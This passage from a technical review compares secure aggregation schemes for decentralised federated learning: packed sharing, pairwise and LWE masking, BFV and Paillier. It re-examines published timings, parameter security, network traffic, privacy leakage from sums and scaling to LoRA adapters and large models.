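The number of neighbours matters much more. In the BFV experiment, each client belonged to about 21 neighbourhoods. If it encrypted its update separately under each neighbourhood's key, the measured 9.96 seconds cover 21 encryptions. When all 100 clients are connected, as in the network of Ghavamipour and colleagues, one joint key is enough, and encryption would take about half a second. Decryption could become slower or faster. Converting the result to every client's own key would require 100 conversions per client and raise the time from 15 seconds to about 72. But when everyone is entitled to the same sum, each client could instead broadcast one decryption share, which should take less than a second. Adding 100 updates would take about 2.6 seconds. The BFV entry for a fully connected network could therefore be between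 about 4 and 84 seconds, depending on details that neither paper specifies.

### One description, two networks

The packed-sharing times imply a CIFAR-10 network with about 1.95 million parameters, while the BFV times imply one with fewer than 200,000. Yet the two papers describe the network in the same words, and neither gives the number of filters, which largely determines its size.

The message volumes that Xu and colleagues report help to estimate the size of their networks. In comparing BFV with COPML, a scheme that secret-shares the gradients, they assume 8-byte messages that each hold nine values and go to 20 recipients. For 79,510 parameters and 500 rounds, this comes to 674 megabytes (of 1,048,576 bytes each), exactly the figure they report for MNIST. For CIFAR-10 they report 3,235 megabytes. They ran 500 rounds on some datasets and 1,000 on others, but do not make clear which. If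 they ran 1,000 rounds on CIFAR-10, that network has about 191,000 parameters. The encryption times support this estimate, since BFV encryption took 2.41 times as long for CIFAR-10 as for MNIST at both key sizes, which also gives about 191,000.

The two teams most likely trained different networks that fit the same description, one with about 100 inputs to its first fully connected layer and the other with about 4,700.

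Adjusting for network size changes the ranking. In the published table, packed sharing takes eight times as long as BFV on CIFAR-10. But Xu and colleagues' BFV code needed 0.32 milliseconds per parameter on both datasets, so for the larger network it would need about 626 seconds, slightly more than the 513 seconds for packed sharing.

One of the copied Paillier times also looks wrong when compared with the other timings in its source paper. With the larger key, encryption, ciphertext addition and decryption each took 2.4 times as long on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST, for both Paillier and BFV. With the smaller key, Paillier encryption took only 2.0 times as long and decryption 1.7 times. If both had taken 2.4 times as long, the CIFAR-10 total would be about 139 seconds instead of 106.

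The ImageNet times are even further from proportional to parameter count. ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million parameters, 147 times as many as the MNIST network, but BFV encryption at the larger size took only 11 times as long, four minutes instead of the 52 that proportional scaling would give. EfficientNet-B0 has 5.3 million parameters, 67 times as many as the MNIST network, but encryption at the smaller size took only 21 times as long.

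The server had 64 processors, and the ImageNet runs may have used more of them per client. Or clients may have encrypted only part of each update. For ResNet-18, the reported traffic, spread over 1,000 rounds, corresponds to about 1.0 million parameters, and the encryption time to about 0.9 million. For EfficientNet-B0, the two estimates are 0.8 and 1.7 million, so partial encryption doesn't hold up well as an explanation either. The ImageNet rows are best left out of any estimate of how BFV scales.

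### How many clients took part

Ghavamipour and colleagues give client counts for only one of their three timing tests. A straight line between the measured times for 10 and 1,000 clients provides an estimate of the counts in the other two.

| Test | From packed sharing | From LWE masking | From pairwise masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 11 clients | 15 clients | no count fits |
| Updates of up to a million values | 47 clients | 40 clients | about 100 clients |

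Pairwise masking took 0.71 seconds in the first test, regardless of the number of clients, but 0.21 seconds on MNIST, even though the update was longer. The MNIST figure must leave out something that the 0.71 seconds include.

The constant 0.71 seconds seems to exclude mask generation and probably most of the key agreements too. A client performs one key agreement with each partner, so even with fast code, a client with 999 partners would need a few tenths of a second longer than a client with nine.

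The estimate of 100 clients in the test with longer updates is based on the time taken to regenerate missing masks. If there had been 47 clients, each random number in a mask would have taken about 23 nanoseconds to generate, five times as long as in the test with 1,000 clients. Some of the difference might be because long vectors no longer fit in the processor's cache.

The client count matters because packed sharing slows down as the group grows. By the same linear estimate, protecting the MNIST network among 100 clients would take about 118 seconds. The published table lists 20.93 seconds, measured with fewer clients, beside a BFV time measured with 100. Packed sharing is therefore faster than BFV in the table, but with 100 clients it would probably take more than four times as long as BFV.

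### Seconds per multiplication

Dividing a measured time by the number of operations gives the time per operation, which can be compared with what a processor can achieve. In compiled code, one core of a modern processor takes a few nanoseconds for a modular multiplication and about one nanosecond for a simple multiply-add, or less with vector instructions.

| Measurement | Operations | Time (s) | Per operation |
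|---|---|---|---|
| Packed sharing, 1,000 clients, 50,000 values (Ghavamipour and colleagues) | 105 million | 694.79 | 6.6 µs |
| Sharing and voting in vectorised Python (Joo and colleagues) | 16 million | 0.119 | 7 ns |
| BFV encryption for MNIST, one key (Xu and colleagues) | 3 million | 9.96 | 3.4 µs |
| The same, if 21 keys | 62 million | 9.96 | 160 ns |
| LWE masking, single core (Stevens and colleagues) | 71 million | 0.080 | 1.1 ns |
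| LWE masking, extra time for a million values (Ghavamipour and colleagues) | 1.4 billion | 0.07 | 0.05 ns |

The slowest and fastest timings come from the same paper and the same machine, where packed sharing ran more than 100,000 times slower per operation than LWE masking. The mathematics does not explain a gap this large.

Packed sharing is slow here even for Python, where an ordinary loop does a multiplication and a remainder in about a tenth of a microsecond. The code may have recomputed the interpolation weights for every polynomial instead of storing them, which would add many multiplications. At the speed of Joo and colleagues' vectorised code, which used much smaller numbers, the 695 seconds would fall to less than one.

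The reported time for LWE masking is possible only if a GPU or all the processor's cores computed the two matrix products from a stored matrix. The products need 5.7 gigabytes of data, and reading that in 0.07 seconds requires about 80 gigabytes per second, far more than a single core can read. The client would also have to draw a million noise values and add up several dozen masked updates in that time, so the timer probably left out some of the smaller steps. If the products ran on the GPU, the test compares a GPU with interpreted Python.

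The BFV figure has a more ordinary explanation. If the client produced only 78 ciphertexts, each took 0.13 seconds to encrypt. That is hundreds of times slower per parameter than the single-core joint-key code of Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, even though their ring was four times as large. If the client encrypted under 21 keys, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 15. A larger modulus would account for most of the remaining gap. Xu and colleagues mention a 512-bit ciphertext modulus, which takes up nine machine words and so multiplies the work by nine. With 21 keys and nine words, the client performs about 560 million multiplications at 18 nanoseconds each, a reasonable speed for a library that also samples noise, on a server where 100 simulated clients share 64 processors.

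### What a key size of 2048 means

The explanation that rescues the BFV timing creates a problem for its security. A larger modulus q needs a larger ring degree n to stay secure. The Homomorphic Encryption Standard, the community document from which Xu and colleagues take the size of their noise, sets these upper limits for 128-bit security, meaning that the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps:

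| Ring degree n | Largest modulus q (bits) |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | 54 |
| 4,096 | 109 |
| 8,192 | 218 |
| 16,384 | 438 |
| 32,768 | 881 |

A 512-bit modulus therefore needs n = 32,768. With n = 2,048, standard estimates indicate that basic lattice reduction, the usual tool for attacking LWE, could recover the key, so encryption would give almost no protection. The 512-bit figure comes from a worked example about noise, with a 64-bit plaintext modulus, and the benchmark may not have used it. But a 64-bit plaintext modulus is also too large for a 54-bit q, so at least one of the stated numbers cannot apply to the smaller key size.

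The message size that Xu and colleagues state does not settle whether the timings can be compared. They count 4,096 bits for a ciphertext that carries 1,024 numbers, or four bits per number, but they also say that fixed-point encoding usually keeps at least 13 binary places.

Under the standard with a 512-bit modulus, the example network would fit in three ciphertexts with n = 32,768, and encrypting them once would take about 22 million modular multiplications. That is about seven times the earlier count of 3 million for BFV and more than the 16.7 million for packed sharing. BFV's advantage in operation counts therefore depends on keeping the modulus small.

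For Paillier, 2,048 bits is the length of the number an attacker has to factor, not a ring degree. NIST rates factoring-based keys of that length at 112 bits of security and keys of 3,072 bits at 128. Of the two rows labelled 2048, the Paillier key is therefore below the usual 128-bit target, and the BFV key meets it only if q is under 55 bits.

A Paillier round on MNIST would take about 147 seconds at 3,072 bits, judging by how the times grew between 2,048 and 4,096 bits. If the BFV timing at n = 2,048 describes a secure setting, Paillier would take 5.8 times as long as BFV, compared with 2.2 times in the published figures.

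Packing also distorts the comparison. Xu and colleagues put 1,024 values into each BFV ciphertext at both ring degrees, n = 2,048 and n = 4,096, but a ciphertext at the larger degree can hold 4,096. Filling the larger ciphertexts would reduce their number from 78 to 20 and the encryption time from 21.4 seconds to about 5.5. If ciphertexts were full at both degrees, doubling n would make encryption only about 10% slower.

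### New attacks in 2026

Security levels assume that no one will find a better attack than those known today. Several results from 2026 are relevant to that assumption, and they affect the schemes differently.

In November, the AI company Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for attacking certain problems on structured lattices, including some versions of ring-LWE, the problem BFV and CKKS rely on for security. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, gives its running time as n^O(log n) when the number of ring components stays fixed. The attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest parameters of NIST's lattice-based encryption standards, and it makes no current parameter set unsafe.

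Raising n adds less security against this attack than against one that takes exponential time. Leaving out the unknown constant in the exponent, n^(log n) rises from 2¹²¹ at n = 2,048 to 2¹⁶⁹ at n = 8,192, while an exponential-time attack would go from 2¹²¹ to 2⁴⁸⁴. These figures illustrate growth and do not estimate the computation an attack needs. CIRG notes that the NIST standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components, whereas the speedup applies when n grows. BFV and CKKS gain strength by raising n, so they are more exposed to improvements in the attack than the NIST standards are. The panel expects such improvements soon.

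Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on mainstream systems, structured or unstructured. Its other results strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, which LWE masks with a fully random matrix rely on. These masks need 56 million multiplications, compared with about 0.5 million for the ring version, but a group now has a stronger reason to use them despite the extra computation. CIRG also mentions separate classical attacks on structured lattices that run in slightly less than exponential time. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.

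LWE can also be attacked with machine learning. Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, train models to recover secrets whose entries are small and mostly zero. Lattice reduction first simplifies most columns of the matrix. The hard part is the "cruel region", the secret entries whose columns stay random. Earlier attacks could recover secrets with at most three non-zero entries there. With larger training sets and repeated examples, they recover denser secrets. The secrets in gradient aggregation are much denser still, since two thirds of the entries of a BFV key share are non-zero on average. But some homomorphic encryption software uses sparse keys to speed up noise resetting. Summing gradients doesn't need noise resetting, so a benchmark that used such keys would take on this risk without any benefit.

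The status of Paillier and Diffie–Hellman is less clear. On 1 December, Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that social media claims of a break of RSA, made before the lattice papers appeared, were false. RSA, like Paillier, relies on factoring. Four days after that report, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

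Anthropic and OpenAI do not name any algorithm in which their models found flaws and will not publish their methods, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Much of today's internet cryptography rests on factoring or on Diffie–Hellman, so either might be affected. If factoring is affected, no Paillier key length in the published timings has a known security level. If Diffie–Hellman is affected, the seeds in pairwise masking have no known security level either. Packed sharing would also be partly affected, because its shares travel over encrypted channels that clients usually set up with Diffie–Hellman. Clients could switch those channels to a post-quantum key exchange without changing the sharing itself.

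### A projection from ten clients

Some published timings for large groups are extrapolated with a formula. In *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection*, Panth and Nigam (2026) present DSFL, a pairwise-masking scheme in which banks exchange masks only within small random groups called shards. For 1,000 banks they give 420.5 seconds for Paillier, 85.2 for the pairwise masking of Bonawitz and colleagues, and 12.4 for DSFL. But they ran only ten simulated banks, on one rented cloud machine. They state that every figure for more than ten banks is an estimate, and they label the table and the headline 34-fold speedup as extrapolated.

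Running the projection backwards gives the times at ten banks, the only size measured. In the projection, the times for Paillier and DSFL grow in proportion to the number of banks, which gives about 4.2 seconds for Paillier and 0.12 seconds for DSFL. The time for full pairwise masking grows with the square of the number of banks, which gives less than 0.01 seconds. By these formulas, pairwise masking, the older protocol, was about 15 times as fast as DSFL at ten banks. The two would take the same time at roughly 145 banks, and DSFL's lead over pairwise masking at 1,000 comes entirely from the assumed quadratic growth.

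That square counts the key exchanges of all the banks together, but each bank performs only N − 1 of them, and the banks work at the same time. If the time grew in proportion to N instead, pairwise masking would take about 0.85 seconds with 1,000 banks and would still be faster. The work of removing masks after dropout does grow with the square of N at a fixed dropout rate, so the assumption of quadratic growth suits a round with many missing banks better than one with none.

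The Paillier projection has a similar flaw. Each bank encrypts only its own update, so its encryption work doesn't depend on the number of banks, N. Only the work of adding ciphertexts grows with N, and one addition takes a few thousandths of the work of one encryption. The projected 420.5 seconds is therefore probably the time one machine would take to encrypt the updates of all 1,000 banks in turn. The formula also assumes one exponentiation per parameter, although a 2,048-bit plaintext can hold about 50 parameters.

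The projected DSFL time also has a gap, because the ten banks formed two shards of five, while Panth and Nigam recommend shards of 20, in which each bank would have 19 partners instead of four. In their test with 20% dropout, the older protocol, by Bonawitz and colleagues, fails to converge because its masks don't cancel. That protocol includes a step that removes those masks, so the test must have left that step out.

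### Conditions for a fair test

A fair test would start from one security target and one set of requirements, and derive the parameters of each scheme from them. For the example network, with 100 clients, 20 colluders, 30% dropout, exact sums and 128-bit security, the earlier counts lead to these settings:

| Scheme | Parameters | Pieces per update |
|---|---|---|
| Packed sharing | T = 20, K = 50, prime of at least 27 bits | 1,591 polynomials |
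| Pairwise masking | 256-bit elliptic-curve keys | 99 pairwise masks and a personal one |
| LWE masking | secret of about 940 entries, 35-bit modulus | one mask, 19 shared polynomials |
| BFV | n = 8,192, modulus of about 130 bits with full smudging noise | 10 ciphertexts |
| Paillier | 3,072-bit modulus, 78 values per plaintext | 1,020 ciphertexts |

BFV and Paillier would need keys with a decryption threshold of 21 to 70 clients, so that 20 colluders cannot decrypt but the 70 clients left after dropout can. The key in the benchmark of Xu and colleagues would not meet this requirement because it needs every share.

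All five implementations should use compiled arithmetic libraries and run on a single core. A second run could then give each scheme every core and a GPU, since the schemes differ in how well they use parallel hardware. Papers should also report operation counts next to the times. Readers could then recognise that a time of several microseconds per multiplication reflects interpreter overhead.

The test would have to actually run 10, 100 and 1,000 clients, state their network connections, and report the slowest client's time separately from the total for all clients. It should list key setup in its own column. Clients should drop out after sharing their secrets and before sending their updates, because the schemes differ most at that point.

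The schemes must also produce equally accurate output, so each would use the same number of binary places and return the same sum. If the test includes differential privacy, all five schemes should add the same total noise. Otherwise the accuracy lost to one scheme's noise looks like an effect of its cryptography, as it did for LWE masking.

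## What computation time leaves out: traffic, leakage from the sum, and larger models

Even a fair test of computing time would miss the time clients spend sending data to each other. Most timings so far come from clients simulated on one machine or cluster, where messages take almost no time.

### Bytes sent for the example network

The counts below use the parameters of the fair test, with 100 clients, 20 colluders and 30% dropout. An unprotected update of the example network takes 318 kilobytes at 32 bits per value. Over the internet, a client normally uploads a separate copy for each recipient, so in a fully connected group it uploads 99 copies, or 31.5 megabytes.

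Masking adds little to this traffic, because a masked number is about as long as the original. Pairwise masking needs another 0.3 megabytes for keys and shares, and LWE masking needs 35 bits per value instead of 32. Encryption expands the data much more. A BFV ciphertext with n = 8,192 and a 130-bit modulus takes 266 kilobytes, so ten of them take 2.7 megabytes, and the client's decryption shares take another 1.3 megabytes. A Paillier ciphertext is twice as long as the key, so 1,020 of them take 0.8 megabytes, and the partial decryptions take the same amount again.

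Packed sharing sends less data than unprotected aggregation. Each client sends every other client 1,591 numbers, about 6 kilobytes, and later broadcasts totals of the same size.

With 20 neighbours, each client takes part in 21 sums. A neighbourhood of 21 that tolerates four colluders and six dropouts can pack only 11 values per polynomial, and the client must send shares to the other 20 members of each neighbourhood. For BFV and Paillier, each client also sends its encrypted sum back to its neighbours, who help decrypt it.

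The times assume a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second and a data-centre link of 10 gigabits per second.

| Scheme | All connected (MB) | 20 neighbours (MB) | Home, all connected (s) | Home, 20 neighbours (s) | Data centre, all connected (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31.5 | 6.4 | 12.6 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| Packed sharing | 1.3 | 12.7 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 0.001 |
| Pairwise masking | 31.8 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 2.6 | 0.03 |
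| LWE masking | 34.5 | 7.1 | 13.8 | 2.8 | 0.03 |
| BFV | 395 | 133 | 158 | 53 | 0.3 |
| Paillier | 155 | 47 | 62 | 19 | 0.1 |

In a data centre, sending the data takes at most a third of a second, so the ranking by computation time holds, but on a home connection the ranking changes. Adding the fully connected upload times on a home connection to the published MNIST times gives about 13 seconds for pairwise masking, 14 for LWE masking, 21 for packed sharing, 122 for Paillier and 184 for BFV. BFV takes longer than Paillier because full smudging noise requires the long modulus. With n = 2,048 and a 54-bit modulus, BFV would send about 160 megabytes, roughly as much as Paillier. Packed sharing would move from third to first if its code ran in about a second, the time estimated from its operation count.

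Packed sharing has low traffic because it divides the adding among the clients, and the other schemes could do the same. Anyone can add masked updates or ciphertexts, so each of the 100 clients could add one hundredth of the positions and send the result to the rest. A client would then upload about 0.7 megabytes with LWE masking, 1.0 with pairwise masking, 3.1 with Paillier and 7.9 with BFV, compared with 0.6 in an unprotected round. If a client dropped out, its hundredth of the sum would be lost, so the group would need spare copies. Neither Ghavamipour and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues divide the adding this way.

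Both teams also published traffic estimates, which don't agree with these counts. Ghavamipour and colleagues estimated traffic from formulas and didn't measure it. In these formulas, each client's traffic grows with the square of the number of clients for LWE masking, but only linearly for pairwise masking. A client in either scheme sends one masked vector to each of the others, so the extra factor probably comes from counting the whole network's traffic as one client's.

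Xu and colleagues report that BFV sends 57 megabytes over a whole MNIST training run, and that COPML, the scheme that secret-shares gradients, sends 708. But they assume BFV ciphertexts of 4,096 bits. At n = 2,048 and a 54-bit modulus, a ciphertext has 221,184 bits, 54 times as many. At that size, BFV would send about 3,060 megabytes, over four times as much as COPML.

### Simulating a whole round

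Ngong, Gibson and Near (2023) built OLYMPIA, a simulator that combines computation with network delays, because few researchers can rent 10,000 machines to time one protocol. It runs and times each client's code in turn on a single computer. When several clients would be working at once, it counts only the slowest. It then adds a delay for every message, based on real internet speed tests and the distance between the clients. The user can also cap the bandwidth and make a share of the clients drop out.

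Ngong and colleagues compared six single-server protocols: Shamir sharing of every value, the LWE masking of Stevens and colleagues, the pairwise masking of Bonawitz and colleagues, Bell and colleagues' sparse-graph version of it, and two newer combinations, ACORN and Sharing Sharing. ACORN uses a sparse graph with LWE-based masks. Sharing Sharing splits each input into two random parts and adds the parts within small groups. The tests assumed that 5% of participants colluded and 5% dropped out.

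These are the times in seconds for a full round with 64 clients and 10,000 values per update. The right-hand column gives times for versions that also protect against clients that don't follow the protocol.

| Protocol | Semi-honest clients | Malicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise masking | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Sparse pairwise masking | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| LWE masking | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| ACORN | 5.6 | 5.8 |
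| Sharing Sharing | 10.3 | 23.6 |

Pairwise masking was faster than LWE masking here because the matrix products in LWE masking take longer as the update grows. Near helped design the LWE protocol, so bias towards it can't explain the result. However, LWE masking was slightly faster for updates of 100 values, and Sharing Sharing was the fastest of the three protocols tested with more than 3,000 clients. Higher dropout would also have slowed pairwise masking the most.

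Ngong and colleagues checked the simulator by running the protocols on a real cluster with 5, 10 and 20 clients. The simulated times were slightly too short but followed the same trends. This check can't confirm the results for 10,000 clients, and the times still depend on the quality of each protocol's Python code.

Their main finding is that computation takes up most of a round. Delaying each message by up to a second or limiting each client to 1 megabit per second made little difference, but limiting the server to that speed slowed every protocol a lot.

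The finding about client bandwidth doesn't carry over to training without a server. The bandwidth test used updates of 100 values, about 400 bytes. At 1 megabit per second, a client would need 2.5 seconds to send an update of the example network to a server and more than four minutes to send it to 99 other clients. Each client would also have to receive everything the server received in the simulation, so the result for the slow server is the relevant one. Ngong and colleagues say the simulator can run peer-to-peer protocols with extra programming, but they tested none.

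### What the sum gives away

In most schemes, clients send less data when they have fewer neighbours, but a sum over fewer clients protects each of them less. A client with only one neighbour can subtract its own update from the sum and recover its neighbour's, even when the cryptography works correctly.

Sums over changing groups can also expose a client's update. Suppose three clients with the updates 5, −9 and 2 compute their sum, −2. If the first two then sum the same updates without the third client, they get −4. Subtracting this from −2 gives 2, the third client's update. Clients who restart a round after a dropout must therefore train again or accept the first result.

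Overlapping neighbourhoods have the same effect without any restart. Suppose 50 of the 100 clients collude and everyone has 20 random neighbours. Each colluder learns the sum for its own neighbourhood. After subtracting their own updates, the colluders have 50 equations in the 50 honest clients' updates, which they can almost always solve. If all clients are connected, the 50 colluders all receive the same sum, so the extra copies add no information. With 20 colluders and 20 neighbours each, the colluders have only 20 equations for 80 unknowns, so they are very unlikely to isolate anyone's update in one round. Over many rounds they might, using the attack by El Mrini and colleagues, which assumes that gradients change slowly.

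Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, argue that decentralised learning offers no security advantage over federated learning. They trained image classifiers on several kinds of network, including a grid where each client has four neighbours and a real social network of 32 people. A client that only read the messages it received could tell more accurately than in federated learning whether an image was in another client's training set, and could also reconstruct training examples.

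They trace part of the problem to uneven mixing. If five clients form a chain and each averages its model with those of its direct neighbours, the last client's update has a weight of 1/54 when it reaches the first client, compared with 1/5 in federated learning. Each model therefore mostly reflects the data of its owner and the nearest clients, which makes that data easier to infer. More neighbours would improve the mixing, but would also give a curious client more models to compare.

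Pasquini and colleagues conclude that private configurations need fully connected networks, and that this removes the practical advantage of having no server. The equations above support the first claim. The second seems too strong for 100 clients that can all reach each other, since dividing the addition among them keeps the upload to about a megabyte. It holds better for thousands of clients, or for phones that can't easily connect to one another.

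*Noiseless Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* (2024) protects models without adding noise. Each client runs several virtual nodes that exchange random pieces of its model, so a recipient sees only fragments. This makes some attacks harder, such as recovering an image by dividing a neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient, which requires both in the same piece. If a client cut a gradient into ten random pieces, a recipient of one piece would have the bias a tenth of the time, and could then recover only about a tenth of the pixels. But the values in each piece are readable, so the protection depends on what an attacker can do with fragments and how many pieces colluders can collect. Secure aggregation hides every value of an update, so it doesn't have this weakness.

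### How little a serverless group can send

*Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the minimum traffic for a fully connected group without a server when the protection must hold against unlimited computing power. In its setting, clients broadcast twice, at least U of them remain at the end, and each curious client may collude with T others. Secure summation is possible only if U > T + 1. Each client must send at least one number per parameter in the first broadcast and at least 1/(U − T − 1) numbers per parameter in the second.

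Their scheme reaches this minimum with coded pieces of model-length masks, as LightSecAgg does, but the clients broadcast their totals and each surviving client decodes the sum of the masks for itself.

In the example, 70 clients remain and 20 collude (one curious client and 19 helpers), so U − T − 1 is 50. The second broadcast must contain at least 1,591 numbers, which is exactly the size of the totals in packed sharing. LWE masking needs only 19 numbers at this stage. It can go below the minimum because its protection relies on a problem that is hard to solve rather than impossible.

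Li and colleagues leave out the traffic needed to distribute the coded pieces beforehand. Zhu, Wan and Caire (2026) count this traffic in *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning*, though for a system with a server. Their scheme adapts to however many clients drop out, as long as more than T remain. Setting up the masks requires sending N(N − 1) numbers per parameter across the group, which is at most twice the minimum. With 100 clients, each would send 99 numbers per parameter, or 31.5 megabytes for the example network, as much as sending the unprotected update to every other client. The clients can send these numbers in advance, but they need new masks for every round.

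Advance preparation can grow far larger than the traffic it saves. In *Secure Aggregation with Top-K Sparsification in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Tang, Zhu and Tang, 2026), each client sends only the entries of its gradient with the largest magnitudes. The positions of these entries could reveal something about the data, so the client shuffles them with a secret permutation. Sending 1% of the entries gave accuracy comparable to sending them all. For the example network, each copy of the first message would shrink from 318 to about 5 kilobytes.

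But the clients must first secret-share each permutation as a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, together with a masked copy. With 50 values per polynomial, each client uploads about 100 gigabytes, which takes 11 hours on the home connection above. Reusing a permutation would reveal which positions a client selects repeatedly, so clients must also repeat this preparation every round. Tang and colleagues' scheme would therefore suit small models, or clients that can prepare over a fast link and then train over a slow one.

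### Adapters and billions of parameters

The timings so far cover models of up to about 16 million parameters, while language models have billions. Some groups already train models of that size over the internet. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters, on machines on three continents. The training text was public, so the participants had little reason to hide their updates from one another, and they did not use secure aggregation.

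Organisations that fine-tune an existing model on private text often use LoRA, which greatly reduces how much they send. LoRA freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each one. Each correction is the product of two narrow matrices, together called an adapter, and the clients share only these. In *FedAttr* (2026), ten clients fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, which has about three billion parameters, by training 24.1 million adapter parameters each. That is 0.75% of the model's parameters and about 300 times as many as the example network has.

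The table below projects the earlier counts to both sizes, for 100 clients of whom 30 drop out, and none of its figures have been measured. The traffic figures are for the case where the clients divide the adding among themselves. Operations are counted in modular multiplications, except in the pairwise row (random numbers), the LWE row with a random matrix (multiply-adds) and the Paillier row (word-sized products).

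| Scheme | Adapter: operations | Adapter: upload | Ten billion: operations | Ten billion: upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packed sharing | 5.1 billion | 0.38 GB | 2.1 trillion | 158 GB |
| Pairwise masking | 55 billion | 0.19 GB | 23 trillion | 79 GB |
| LWE, random matrix | 45 billion | 0.21 GB | 19 trillion | 87 GB |
| Ring-LWE | 0.3 billion | 0.21 GB | 0.12 trillion | 87 GB |
| BFV | 2.6 billion | 2.3 GB | 1.1 trillion | 965 GB |
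| Paillier | 79 trillion | 0.94 GB | 33 quadrillion | 390 GB |

For an adapter, every scheme but Paillier should take at most a few minutes on one processor core with good code. The choice of scheme matters much more at ten billion parameters. The random matrix for LWE masking would fill about 41 terabytes, so clients would have to regenerate it in pieces for every product. Ring-LWE avoids this and needs the least computation, but it relies on the structured lattices that the 2026 attacks target. Packed Paillier encryption alone would take about five days per round at the speed of Zhang and colleagues' 16-processor machine. Uploading the 79 gigabytes of an unprotected round would take about a minute on the data-centre link and nearly nine hours at home, and masking adds almost nothing to that.

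Few published measurements cover adapters, and most of those use encryption. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) combines LoRA with CKKS encryption and joint decryption, and reports minimal computational overhead. Because the adapters have only 16-bit precision, the small CKKS error causes no loss of accuracy. Encryption hides what a single client's model has memorised from its own text, but not what remains in the combined model.

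*FedShield-LLM* (2025) also encrypts adapters with CKKS and packs 30 million parameters into a few thousand ciphertexts. In its example, LoRA cuts the upload from 1,200 to 120 megabytes, but that is the size of 30 million unencrypted 32-bit values. With the 130-bit modulus used above and one slot per value, the ciphertexts would take about 2 gigabytes, more than the unencrypted 1,200-megabyte upload without LoRA.

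In *SafeLM* (2026), Paillier encryption with a 2,048-bit key makes a client's round 18.6 times as long on one processor thread. The entry lists 35 encrypted parameters. Encrypting 35 numbers takes about a second at most, so an unprotected round would have to last less than a tenth of a second, which is far too short for fine-tuning a language model. Either the parameter count or the slowdown must refer to something else, so the 18.6-fold slowdown can't be used to estimate the time for a full adapter. *SafeLM* also estimates that a GPU could cut the slowdown to about threefold.
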